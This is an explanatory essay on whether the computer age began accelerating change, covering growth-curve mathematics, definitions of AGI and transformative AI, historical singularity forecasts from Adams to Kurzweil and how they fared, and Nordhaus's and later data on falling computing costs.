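# The Computer Age and Forecasts of Transformative Change in the Twenty-First Century

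## What does it mean to say that the computer began a period of rapid change?

The computer age, or information age, is the period that began with the first electronic computers in the mid-1940s. Many forecasters treat its start as a turning point, when something began to change much faster than before. Some of them expect the change to end in a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution, caused by artificial intelligence (AI), within the twenty-first century.

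In 1946 a team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, which Magubane (2026), in *Penn’s ENIAC, the World’s First Electronic Computer, Turns 80*, describes as the first general-purpose, electronic, programmable computer. The transistor, a small solid-state switch that replaced vacuum tubes like those in ENIAC, was invented at Bell Labs in December 1947, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. Artificial intelligence got its name at a Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956, according to Dartmouth's *Our Story*. In 1971 Intel advertised the first microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, which had 2,250 transistors according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989, and CERN's *Web History* dates the release of its software into the public domain to 30 April 1993. Historians can dispute the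 choice of ENIAC as the starting point, since a US court found that its builders had derived the electronic computer from John Vincent Atanasoff's earlier work, but this moves the start by only a few years and doesn't affect any forecast.

A broader version of the claim is that technological change in general has sped up. On the timeline in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), 2.4 million years separate the first stone tools from the control of fire, several thousand years separate agriculture from writing, and 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the moon landing. Many people lived to see both of these last two events. Max Roser's article then argues that because intelligence drives innovation, artificial intelligence could compress several decades of change into a single year. Flight is weak evidence for crediting the computer with the speed-up,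 however, because the Wright brothers flew four decades before ENIAC.

### Three things that could have sped up

The claim that the computer began a period of rapid change may be about the capability of computers, the output of the economy, or the pace at which laws, organisations and habits change. Writers often treat evidence about one of these as direct evidence about the others, but the record gives little support for doing so.

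Computing has grown far faster than the rest of the economy. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the number of arithmetic operations used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, an analyst at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), found that output per person in the countries with the highest technology and income had grown about 2% a year since 1900. He found no sign that this growth was speeding up; if anything, recent data pointed to a slowdown.

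Eighty years of growth at 2% multiply output per person by just under five. Developers of leading models therefore now increase their training compute in one year by about as large a factor as output per person at the frontier has grown since ENIAC. This comparison slightly overstates progress in computing, because companies buy training compute with budgets that have themselves grown fast, and because nobody sustained a fivefold yearly rise through the whole computer age. Still, computing can grow enormously while the economy's growth rate stays the same, although the economy might have slowed without computers. Economic growth can also accelerate without electronic computers. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, another analyst at the foundation, fitted a model to twelve thousand years of estimated world output and found that growth in the nineteenth century, before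 electronic computers existed, rose above the earlier pattern.

The pace of institutional change is harder to measure because there is no agreed unit for it. In *Social Acceleration*, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa (2013) distinguishes the acceleration of technology, including transport, communication and production, from the acceleration of social change, which covers institutions, cultural knowledge and personal relationships. A third kind is the quickening pace of life, which has come about even though people expected technology to give them more free time. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, Rosa complains that almost every study of acceleration focuses on one of these kinds and wrongly treats the others as forms of it.

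Rosa's scheme has no separate category for economic growth, so it does not correspond exactly to the division between computing, economy and institutions. It does, however, challenge the assumption that institutions stand still while technology advances. If institutions have also sped up, then institutional lag, the delay between a technical change and the response of laws, agencies and organisations, depends on the difference between the two speeds, which cannot be found by measuring technology alone.

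### Growth rates and the shapes of curves

The doubling time of a steadily growing quantity is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 2% growth a year, the factor is 1.02 and the doubling time is 35 years. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives the growth rate of the world economy since 1900 as 3% a year, which means a doubling time of about 23 years. At 30%, the doubling time is a little over two and a half years. A quantity that grows fivefold each year doubles every 5.2 months.

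Accelerating change, as a claim about history, means that the growth rate itself rises. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 30% a year gains 30 in the first year, 39 in the second and about 51 in the third, so the line on an ordinary graph bends upward even though the growth rate is constant. Growth can also stay very fast while its rate falls. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than during the surge of 2023.

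In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out the main shapes of growth starting from one equation, dA/dt = k × Aʳ, where the exponent r measures how strongly a quantity A feeds back into its own growth. When r is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so doubling times shrink as A rises and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve adds a drag that is negligible at first and grows as A approaches a ceiling K; the usual form is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The made-up numbers below show how many years each doubling takes under the three shapes, with r equal to 2 for the hyperbolic case.

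| Level | Steady growth | Hyperbolic growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 4 | 10 | 5 | 10.1 |
| 4 to 8 | 10 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 10 | 1.25 | 11.1 |
| 16 to 32 | 10 | 0.63 | 12.9 |
| 32 to 64 | 10 | 0.31 | 18.9 |
| 64 to 128 | 10 | 0.16 | never |

In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20, so the curve passes every finite level before year 20, when the steadily growing quantity has only reached 4. The S-curve is easy to mistake for steady growth at first. Its first three doublings take 30.6 years, against 30 for steady growth, a difference too small for any real measurement of a technology to detect. By the time the difference is clear, the quantity has used up much of its room to grow.

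Growth can speed up forever without becoming infinite by any particular date, so a forecaster who shows that doubling times are shrinking has not yet shown that growth must explode by some particular year. Ord argues that recent models of AI progress have blurred this distinction. Suppose successive doublings take 10 years, 5, 3⅓, 2½, 2 and so on, each being 10 divided by its place in the sequence. The sum of these times grows without limit, so the curve keeps speeding up but is still finite at every date. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A × log A, which gives growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time.

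When a fitted curve reaches infinity, it is sensible to assume that something outside the model will intervene first. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and announced, apparently tongue in cheek, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fallen by half, as Roodman notes. Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models expects a literal infinity. A more modest defence of the models is that a hyperbola might describe growth well across many orders of magnitude before it fails, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve.

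Current AI offers a live case of the difficulty. In February 2026 *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) set an S-curve against the exponential that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had fitted to AI progress. The S-curve had the smaller error, but it also had more parameters to adjust, and the paper concedes that this makes the contest with METR's curve less than rigorous. Its forecast was a plateau in the near future, unless another advance arrived on the scale of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Nine months later Epoch AI still had the frontier of its capability index rising by 14 points a year, which is not what a plateau looks like. (Points on such an index have no natural doubling time, so the figure cannot say which of the three shapes AI capability follows.)

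### Three names for the destination

Forecasts of radical change usually aim at one of three events, and the definitions differ more than the casual use of the words suggests.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a program, or a group of programs, that can match any person at nearly all mental work without costing more than that person would. A system that matched every expert but cost a hundred times an expert's salary would therefore not count as AGI.

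Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens this definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it climbed back to 84 the next year, output would have grown by 40% that year, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

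Transformative AI is the loosest and most ambitious of the three. In 2016 Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most readers imagined something far smaller. To correct them, Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than any other on the chart, including those that followed the Black Death, both world wars, and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, the third of which was the computer's. By this standard, the computer age has not yet been a transformation, and anyone who forecasts one is predicting a break with the computer's record as well as a continuation of it.

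Some authors define the term by a number or a mechanism. Davidson reports that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at the foundation, used it for AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, which makes it nearly the same as explosive growth. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes a shift from an economy limited by human intelligence to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes levels of impact and judges that even mass surveillance, a grave effect already possible then, fell far short of an industrial revolution.

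These events could happen at different times, so a date for one does not apply to the others. AI might transform a society without matching people at everything, and AGI might exist for years while regulation or a shortage of energy or factories kept output growth well below 30%.

### Why the starting date matters

Forecasters who extrapolate have to decide which past years resemble the years to come, and they make that decision when they choose a period's starting date. In Davidson's work on growth, output per person in the United States since 1870 suggests growth of about 2% a year until 2100, while world output since 10,000 BCE suggests that growth rates will keep rising and become explosive within decades. Davidson puts more weight on the recent series for the near future and more on the long one for distant dates, which is reasonable but does not resolve the conflict between them.

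The same choice arises for AI. Researchers have gone seventy years without achieving AGI if we count from the Dartmouth workshop, but only twenty-six if serious attempts began in 2000, and the longer count is more discouraging. Davidson calls this starting date the regime start-time. Economic historians who divide the past into growth modes, long periods each with a roughly steady growth rate, must similarly decide whether the computer began a new one. Even for computing hardware, establishing a break in the 1940s requires data on machine performance, since a famous invention need not coincide with a change of trend.

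In Ouishare's interview *We have become too fast for nature*, Rosa traces acceleration to the eighteenth century, with later surges during industrialisation, with the assembly line, and in the 1990s, when the internet coincided with the fall of the Berlin Wall and the deregulation of markets. On that chronology, acceleration was already two centuries old when the computer arrived, and the internet was only one of three causes of the latest surge.

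Forecasters draw two inferences from the computer age. The first is that because progress has accelerated, AGI, transformative AI or explosive growth will arrive soon. This follows only if the forecast event depends on the quantity that accelerated, and if that quantity keeps growing for long enough to bring the event about. The second is that because technology changes quickly, institutions will fall behind and be unable to regulate or even understand it. This depends on how quickly institutions can respond, which a curve of computing power does not show.

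## Who first drew forecasts of radical change from the computer, and how have their dates fared?

People were using accelerating progress to predict the date of its climax before the electronic computer existed. Henry Adams, an American historian, did so twice. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, counting both the tonnage and the better engines that burned it. He checked this rate against an ocean steamer of 1905 with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure once for each of the seven preceding decades gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He concluded that if progress continued at that rate, all Americans alive in 2000 would have "unlimited power" at their command.

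A quantity that doubles every ten years grows 1,024-fold in a century. World coal output grew only severalfold in the twentieth century, so its growth fell below the forecast's rate long before 2000. Adams had considered a limit to growth and dismissed it. Two generations of thinkers, including John Stuart Mill, had expected a stationary period after the first burst of steam power, but by 1904 they seemed to have been wrong.

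Five years later, Adams (1909) gave a date for the end in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He derived it from a rule that each historical phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before, and used coal only as a sign that human thought is accelerating. A "mechanical" phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An "electric" phase would therefore last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the AI debate from Georgetown University's government department, Fisher and Severini (2025) conflate the two essays by presenting the forecast as an extrapolation from coal that ends in or before 2025.

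The rule takes the square root of a length of time, so its results depend on the unit, which is a worse fault than its date. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, so the next phase lasts 60 months and the one after it less than eight. The limit then arrives in 1905, more than three years before Adams finished the essay.

### Machines that design machines

The word "singularity" entered the debate through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He gave no date for the conversation or the event, did not mention thinking machines, and left it unclear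 which of them made the remark. He also recorded that von Neumann correctly foresaw much of the Second World War but wrongly thought a new calamity extremely likely almost immediately after it.

Von Neumann came closer to describing a mechanism in his 1949 lectures, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He argued that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others more complex than themselves, and that this process can become "explosive". Two years later, Alan Turing wrote that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon surpass people, and that we should expect them to take control.

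In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

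Good attributes the transformation to one particular feedback loop instead of to progress in general, so his argument no longer needs a long historical curve. But a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, or take a long time to do it. If every redesign brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too fast, which Good's definition does not guarantee.

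Nobody had built such a machine by 2000, and nobody has as of December 2026. Since "more probable than not" may mean a chance of 51%, the missed date is only weak evidence against his judgement. His engineering guesses were much more accurate. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his view that it would have to be "ultraparallel". Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, and they run on chips that carry out thousands of operations at once.

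### From computing power to minds

Good's date was a judgement, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate one. He estimated how much computing a brain does and extended the falling price of computing until a cheap machine could do as much. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) begins with the retina, because engineers knew roughly how to program its work of detecting edges and motion. Moravec estimated that this work took 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, and predicted that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s.

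Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he had scaled up from the retina by counting neurons instead of comparing volumes. This gave an estimate for the brain of 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later figure. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by only five years.

Larger errors were possible, though. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. At the same rate of price decline, the smaller gap would take fifteen years to close and the larger one fifty, putting parity in 2007 or 2042.

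Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. Grace (2015), a researcher who studies AI forecasts, compared prices at the time with his curve and found them fairly consistent. She estimated that a billion arithmetic operations per second cost $3, where the curve implied $1. By the conversion she used, his 100 million MIPS are about 43 trillion such operations per second. The peak speed of home computer graphics cards priced at one or two thousand dollars passed that figure in the early 2020s.

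His forecasts of what the hardware would do have been less accurate. In the late 1990s he expected that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people and about as clever as lizards that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By then companies sold small robotic vacuum cleaners, but nothing like the robots he described. He had linked the two forecasts by claiming that AI tends to improve as quickly as researchers get faster computers, which was too optimistic for household work. He expected a freely moving machine with a human's intellectual abilities by 2040.

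Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, relied on the same hardware trend but gave a range of dates. He first published the idea in a January 1983 magazine column, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicted in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would pass beyond our understanding. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that this would happen within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same for the previous thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

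Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, but Vinge expected the software to need many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

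Unusually for this literature, Vinge also described what we would see if his forecast were wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. Machines would become very powerful but never set off runaway growth in intelligence. Computing power kept growing in those years, which supports his premise about hardware but leaves open whether more hardware leads to superhuman intelligence.

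### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec's and Vinge's forecasts both depended on the hardware curve continuing, but every kind of hardware eventually reaches a physical limit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a reason to expect the curve to continue past these limits, which he called the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. Each follows an S-curve and levels off near its ceiling. As one flattens, another takes over, builds on what the old one made possible, and climbs more steeply. Together, these S-curves form a long exponential.

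Some made-up numbers show what this requires. If each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and takes ten years to reach it, the whole series grows a steady tenfold per decade, although each technology levels off. If the first takes ten years, the second eight and the third six, the growth rate also rises.

Kurzweil believes that the growth rate of computing power is itself rising. In a talk in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he described plotting forty-nine calculating machines, going back to 1900, on a graph where a constant rate of growth makes a straight line, and he found that the line bent upward. By his account, computing power doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end.

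Other figures in the talk are weaker evidence than they sound. He said that it took ninety years to reach the first MIPS per thousand dollars, and that by 2000 the industry was adding another every day. Steady exponential growth produces the same kind of contrast, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

Extending the past curve into the future is riskier. It assumes that a successor will always be ready when the current technology flattens, and that each successor will raise the ceiling by about the same proportion. In 2000 the industry expected that within ten to twenty years transistors would have features only a few atoms wide and could shrink no further. Kurzweil answered that a new kind of hardware had taken over whenever an earlier kind reached its limits. His expectation that this would continue is reasonable, but it is based on only a handful of cases,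 and no law of physics guarantees another.

Kurzweil also extended the law far beyond computers. He plotted the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, the origin of life, brains and human technology on his largest curve, with the Singularity in the mid-2040s. According to *Technological singularity*, an encyclopedia article, he chose 2045 as the date when he expected computer-based intelligence to far exceed all human brainpower combined. The evidence is weaker for this broader claim because the "increasing order" that he finds in the universe has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike the price and speed of computers.

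His best result came from the narrow end of the theory. He worked out how many moves ahead a machine must look to play chess at world championship level, extended the speed of special-purpose computers, and predicted that one would beat the champion in 1998. It happened in 1997. Chess suited the method because a program that searched faster played better, so the quantity he extrapolated was close to the one that decided the match. (He chose this example himself, along with his forecast that something like the World Wide Web would emerge in the late 1990s.)

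### The reply that the whole curve is an S

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that everything that grows under competition meets limits, so the long exponential is only the first half of a larger S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. With that reply, Kurzweil gives up the claim that growth must continue indefinitely and disputes only the timing.

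Modis's own 2005 forecast of internet use also failed. He fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the share in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had offered the number as a rough idea more than a scientific prediction. Even so, the case suited his method, because a share of a population cannot pass 100% and internet use had to level off somewhere. The shape of his curve was right, but its ceiling was twenty percentage points too low. Nobody knows what the ceiling is for technology as a whole, or whether there is one.

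In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted innovations instead of fitting a curve to milestones. He took a published chronology of important innovations, divided the number in each period by the world's population, and found that the rate had peaked in 1873 and fallen since. Much of that decline comes from dividing by population, which more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005. Innovations per person could fall by three quarters while the number per year stayed the same. The pace at which people's lives change presumably depends on the total, since an invention made anywhere can spread everywhere. The count is also biased against the recent past, because an innovation's importance can take decades to recognise. Huebner's count is better evidence for a rise in the number of people each invention takes than for a slowdown in technological change.

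### The forecasts in December 2026

| Forecast | Date given | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams (1904): Americans control unlimited power | 2000 | Missed |
| Adams (1909): thought reaches its limit | 1921, or about 2025 | Cannot be scored |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec: brain-level hardware in cheap machines | 2020s | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
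| Moravec: person-sized robots that do household chores | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2000): as much progress in twenty years as in the whole twentieth century | 2020 | Cannot be scored |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Adams's forecast of a limit of thought cannot be checked because he never described anything an observer could look for. He allowed that the limit might bring an indefinitely long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces, and almost any state of the world in 1921 or 2025 would fall between the two.

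Whether Kurzweil is right to equate twenty years of progress with a century's depends on how progress is measured. At the 3% annual growth that Davidson gives for the period since 1900, world output multiplies by about 19 in a century and by 1.8 in twenty years, so the claim fails badly if progress means proportional growth. If progress means the amount of output added, twenty years add about 85% as much as the preceding century did, and the claim is nearly true even if growth has not accelerated.

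Computing shows the same split, depending on whether progress is measured by the amount gained or by the number of doublings. A quantity that doubles every year gains as much in one year as in all the years before, so by the first measure Kurzweil needed only until 2001 to match the twentieth century's progress. By the second, twenty years of yearly doubling would fall short, since they make only twenty doublings and, by his own figures, the twentieth century had at least thirty-three.

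Moravec's hardware forecast stands out in the table because he extrapolated the same thing he was forecasting. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all needed a further step, from computing or machine design to superhuman intelligence, and we cannot yet tell from the record whether that step is sound. Good expected superhuman intelligence too early. Vinge was right that it would not come before 2005, though most people in 1993 would have said the same, and his forecast has four years left.

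### Is it only a choice of curve?

Fisher and Severini believe such disputes are fundamentally philosophical. They divide the writers into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics. In their view, the two camps disagree because they answer three questions differently: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a period of history a forecaster should use, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. They hold that none of the three answers can be proved scientifically.

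Much of the record supports them. Kurzweil and Modis shared data and agreed that single technologies follow S-curves, yet Kurzweil saw an exponential where Modis saw half of an S-curve. Adams moved his date for the end of human thought by a century when he assumed that one phase would last longer. Fisher and Severini also suspect that the same assumptions reappear in less obvious forms. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on expert surveys instead. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators ran, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. People who already took the Singularity seriously may therefore have been overrepresented. This is a good reason to distrust the surveys' dates, though it does not establish where the respondents got their opinions.

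Evidence can settle some of these forecasts. Forecasters made measurable predictions about internet use, the price of computing and the world chess championship, and events proved them right or wrong within about twenty years. Evidence cannot settle forecasts about "technology" or "order" because these have no unit of measurement.

On the third question, Fisher and Severini compare the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles to further invention, with the growth of innovations that overcome them. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, advances steadily if the two keep pace, and reaches a singularity if innovations grow faster. They cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. This is evidence against easy acceleration, and a forecaster who expects a singularity has to explain what will reverse or outweigh that decline.

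Good's argument fits their scheme least well. It requires non-biological intelligence to be possible, but it doesn't rely on a period of history or a fitted curve. It depends on how much better each generation of machines can make the next, which researchers can begin to measure once machines do part of the design work.

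## When did computing itself speed up, and by how much?

Kurzweil's graph of calculating machines suggests that the electronic computer only continued an acceleration already under way. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), used a much larger set of machines and instead found slow progress until the Second World War, followed by a sharp acceleration.

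### From clerks to computers

Nordhaus gathered data on 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the desktop computers of 2006. He measured computer power relative to a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. For machines up to about 1944, he mostly used addition time, since nearly all commercial machines before the war could only add. For early electronic computers, he used a formula that also included memory and the time for input and output. From the 1980s, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing machines. He then linked all these measures into one series. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life and adding interest and running costs.

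The early machines were not much faster than people. Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk could add up a column of figures in nine minutes by hand or a minute and a half with a machine. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user won four of five contests against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. Nordhaus estimates that the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the capability of a skilled clerk.

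He estimates that gains before the 1940s were around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. His statistical fit to prices gives only 0.6% a year before 1945, which is within the margin of error of zero. Even at 3%, the cost of a calculation would have taken 23 years to halve, which is hard to reconcile with the three-year doubling that Kurzweil found for the early twentieth century.

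Nordhaus used a Chow test to date the break. Suppose we plot the cost of computing on a scale where a steady decline makes a straight line. The test compares one line fitted to all the machines with separate lines fitted to the machines before and after a chosen year. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test counts a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. The best-fitting year was 1944, but it was not clearly distinguishable from neighbouring years. We therefore cannot determine from the test whether the speed-up came from the wartime machines built from electrical relays or the first electronic ones.

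Nordhaus states his results as logarithmic rates, which differ from ordinary percentages when change is fast. A logarithmic decline of 45% a year multiplies the cost by e^−0.45, or about 0.64, so a calculation that costs $100 this year costs about $64 next year. At that rate the cost halves in about a year and a half (0.693 divided by 0.45). The table converts all his rates this way.

| Period | Logarithmic decline in cost per year | Ordinary decline per year | Time to halve |
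|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 46% | 1.1 years |

Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the decline after 1945. The decline was well under way before 1965, when Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. This pattern, later called Moore's law, describes only part of the decline and cannot explain how it began.

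The table also fits poorly with Kurzweil's view that new kinds of hardware drive the acceleration. The slowest postwar decade and the fastest both came in the microprocessor era, and the fastest began fourteen years after Intel's first microprocessor. Nordhaus also notes that the basic design of computers hardly changed in the last three decades of his series.

### How far to trust the series

The data before 1945 are sparse. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only twelve of them. Estimates of early machines' performance varied by as much as a factor of three. Spread over the forty-five years from 1900 to 1945, an error that large would change the annual growth rate by only about 2.4 percentage points, compared with the jump of more than forty points.

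Nordhaus changed his measure of computing power in about 1944, the same year as the break. If the new formula overstated the power of electronic machines, it could have created a jump by itself. Two of his checks make this unlikely. From 1900 to 1978, his index grew at very nearly the same rate as the speed of addition, which was measured the same way throughout. A colleague also had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. This direct test put the machine at 470 billion times the power of a person, compared with 410 billion from the chained index, so chaining the measures had added little error over the whole period.

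The evidence for the 1985 acceleration is weaker, because it also coincides with a change in the measure of performance, from instructions per second to benchmark programs, and the check against addition ends in 1978. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, offers some independent support. The clock speed of the median machine in the sample rose by about 4% a year between the 1970s and the 1980s, and by 30% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s.

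The slow decade before 1985 is harder to interpret because Nordhaus's two methods date the slowdown differently and he left its cause open. The slowdown may be partly because small personal computers had entered the sample, since the median machine of the 1980s had only half the memory of its 1970s counterpart.

Nordhaus also leaves out networks, portability, and both the cost and the contribution of software. The tasks changed too, and a modern benchmark may include a simulation of quantum physics that nobody in 1920 could have run on a calculator at any price. He concludes that the true cost of computing has probably fallen even faster than his figures show. That seems right for the period as a whole, but we can't infer from it in which decades his figures most understate the decline.

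### Slower progress after 2000

The Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended this work to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They report that the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell by 19.5% a year from 2000 to 2005, compared with Nordhaus's 61%. Most of the difference arises because they used base-10 logarithms and Nordhaus used natural logarithms. Multiplying their figures by 2.3 makes them comparable with his and turns 19.5% into 45%.

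The cost fell fast enough to halve every 1.5 years in 2000–05, every 3.4 years in 2005–15, and about every 21 years in 2015–22. Some of the slowdown has a physical cause. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption, because smaller transistors needed proportionally less power. When that stopped working, faster chips became too hot, so clock speeds stalled and manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. Extra cores do little for a program unless it can split its work into parts that run at the same time.

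Coyle and Hampton say that the decline in cost did not slow until the mid-2010s. This fits their measures of how many tasks a processor can complete in a given time, but their cost figures show a marked slowdown from 2005. The figure for 2015–22 also depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks it averages. On that benchmark, the cost rose by about 15% a year, perhaps because demand for such chips grew and the pandemic disrupted supply. Without it, the halving time is about eight years instead of 21.

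Ordinary processors also became a less complete measure of computing in these years. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to render video, do many calculations at once, which suits the training of neural networks. The cost of computing on GPUs halved every 2.1 years before 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022, a much smaller slowdown than for ordinary processors.

Nobody had data on the share of the world's computing done on GPUs, so Coyle and Hampton tried different assumptions. If that share reached 5% by 2022, the combined cost of computing halved every 16 years after 2015. If the share reached 50%, the cost halved every 3.6 years. The severity of the slowdown depends heavily on whose computing we mean, and it was mild for AI developers.

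More recent figures for AI chips look like a recovery. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. That is a logarithmic rate of 40% a year, a little below the 45% average Nordhaus found for 1945–2006. The estimate covers a short period and depends largely on one new generation of chips, Blackwell. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell.

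### What grew faster in the 2010s

Hardware costs therefore did not start falling faster in the 2010s. The rapid growth that people associate with modern AI is mainly in how much computing developers use and how well they use it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI finds for leading language models since 2020. The paper also estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so training a model to a fixed level of performance takes about a third as much compute each year as the year before. Using 4.5 times as much compute with methods three times as efficient is equivalent to using 13.5 times as much compute with the old methods. The paper calls this combined measure effective training compute and puts its growth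 at over tenfold a year.

It then adds threefold a year for improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools. That figure is an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic and deserves less weight than the others. The estimates of raw compute also have wide margins of error, because the leading companies no longer publish the size of their training runs and outsiders have to guess. For 2022–24, the paper gives a 90% range of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold growth a year.

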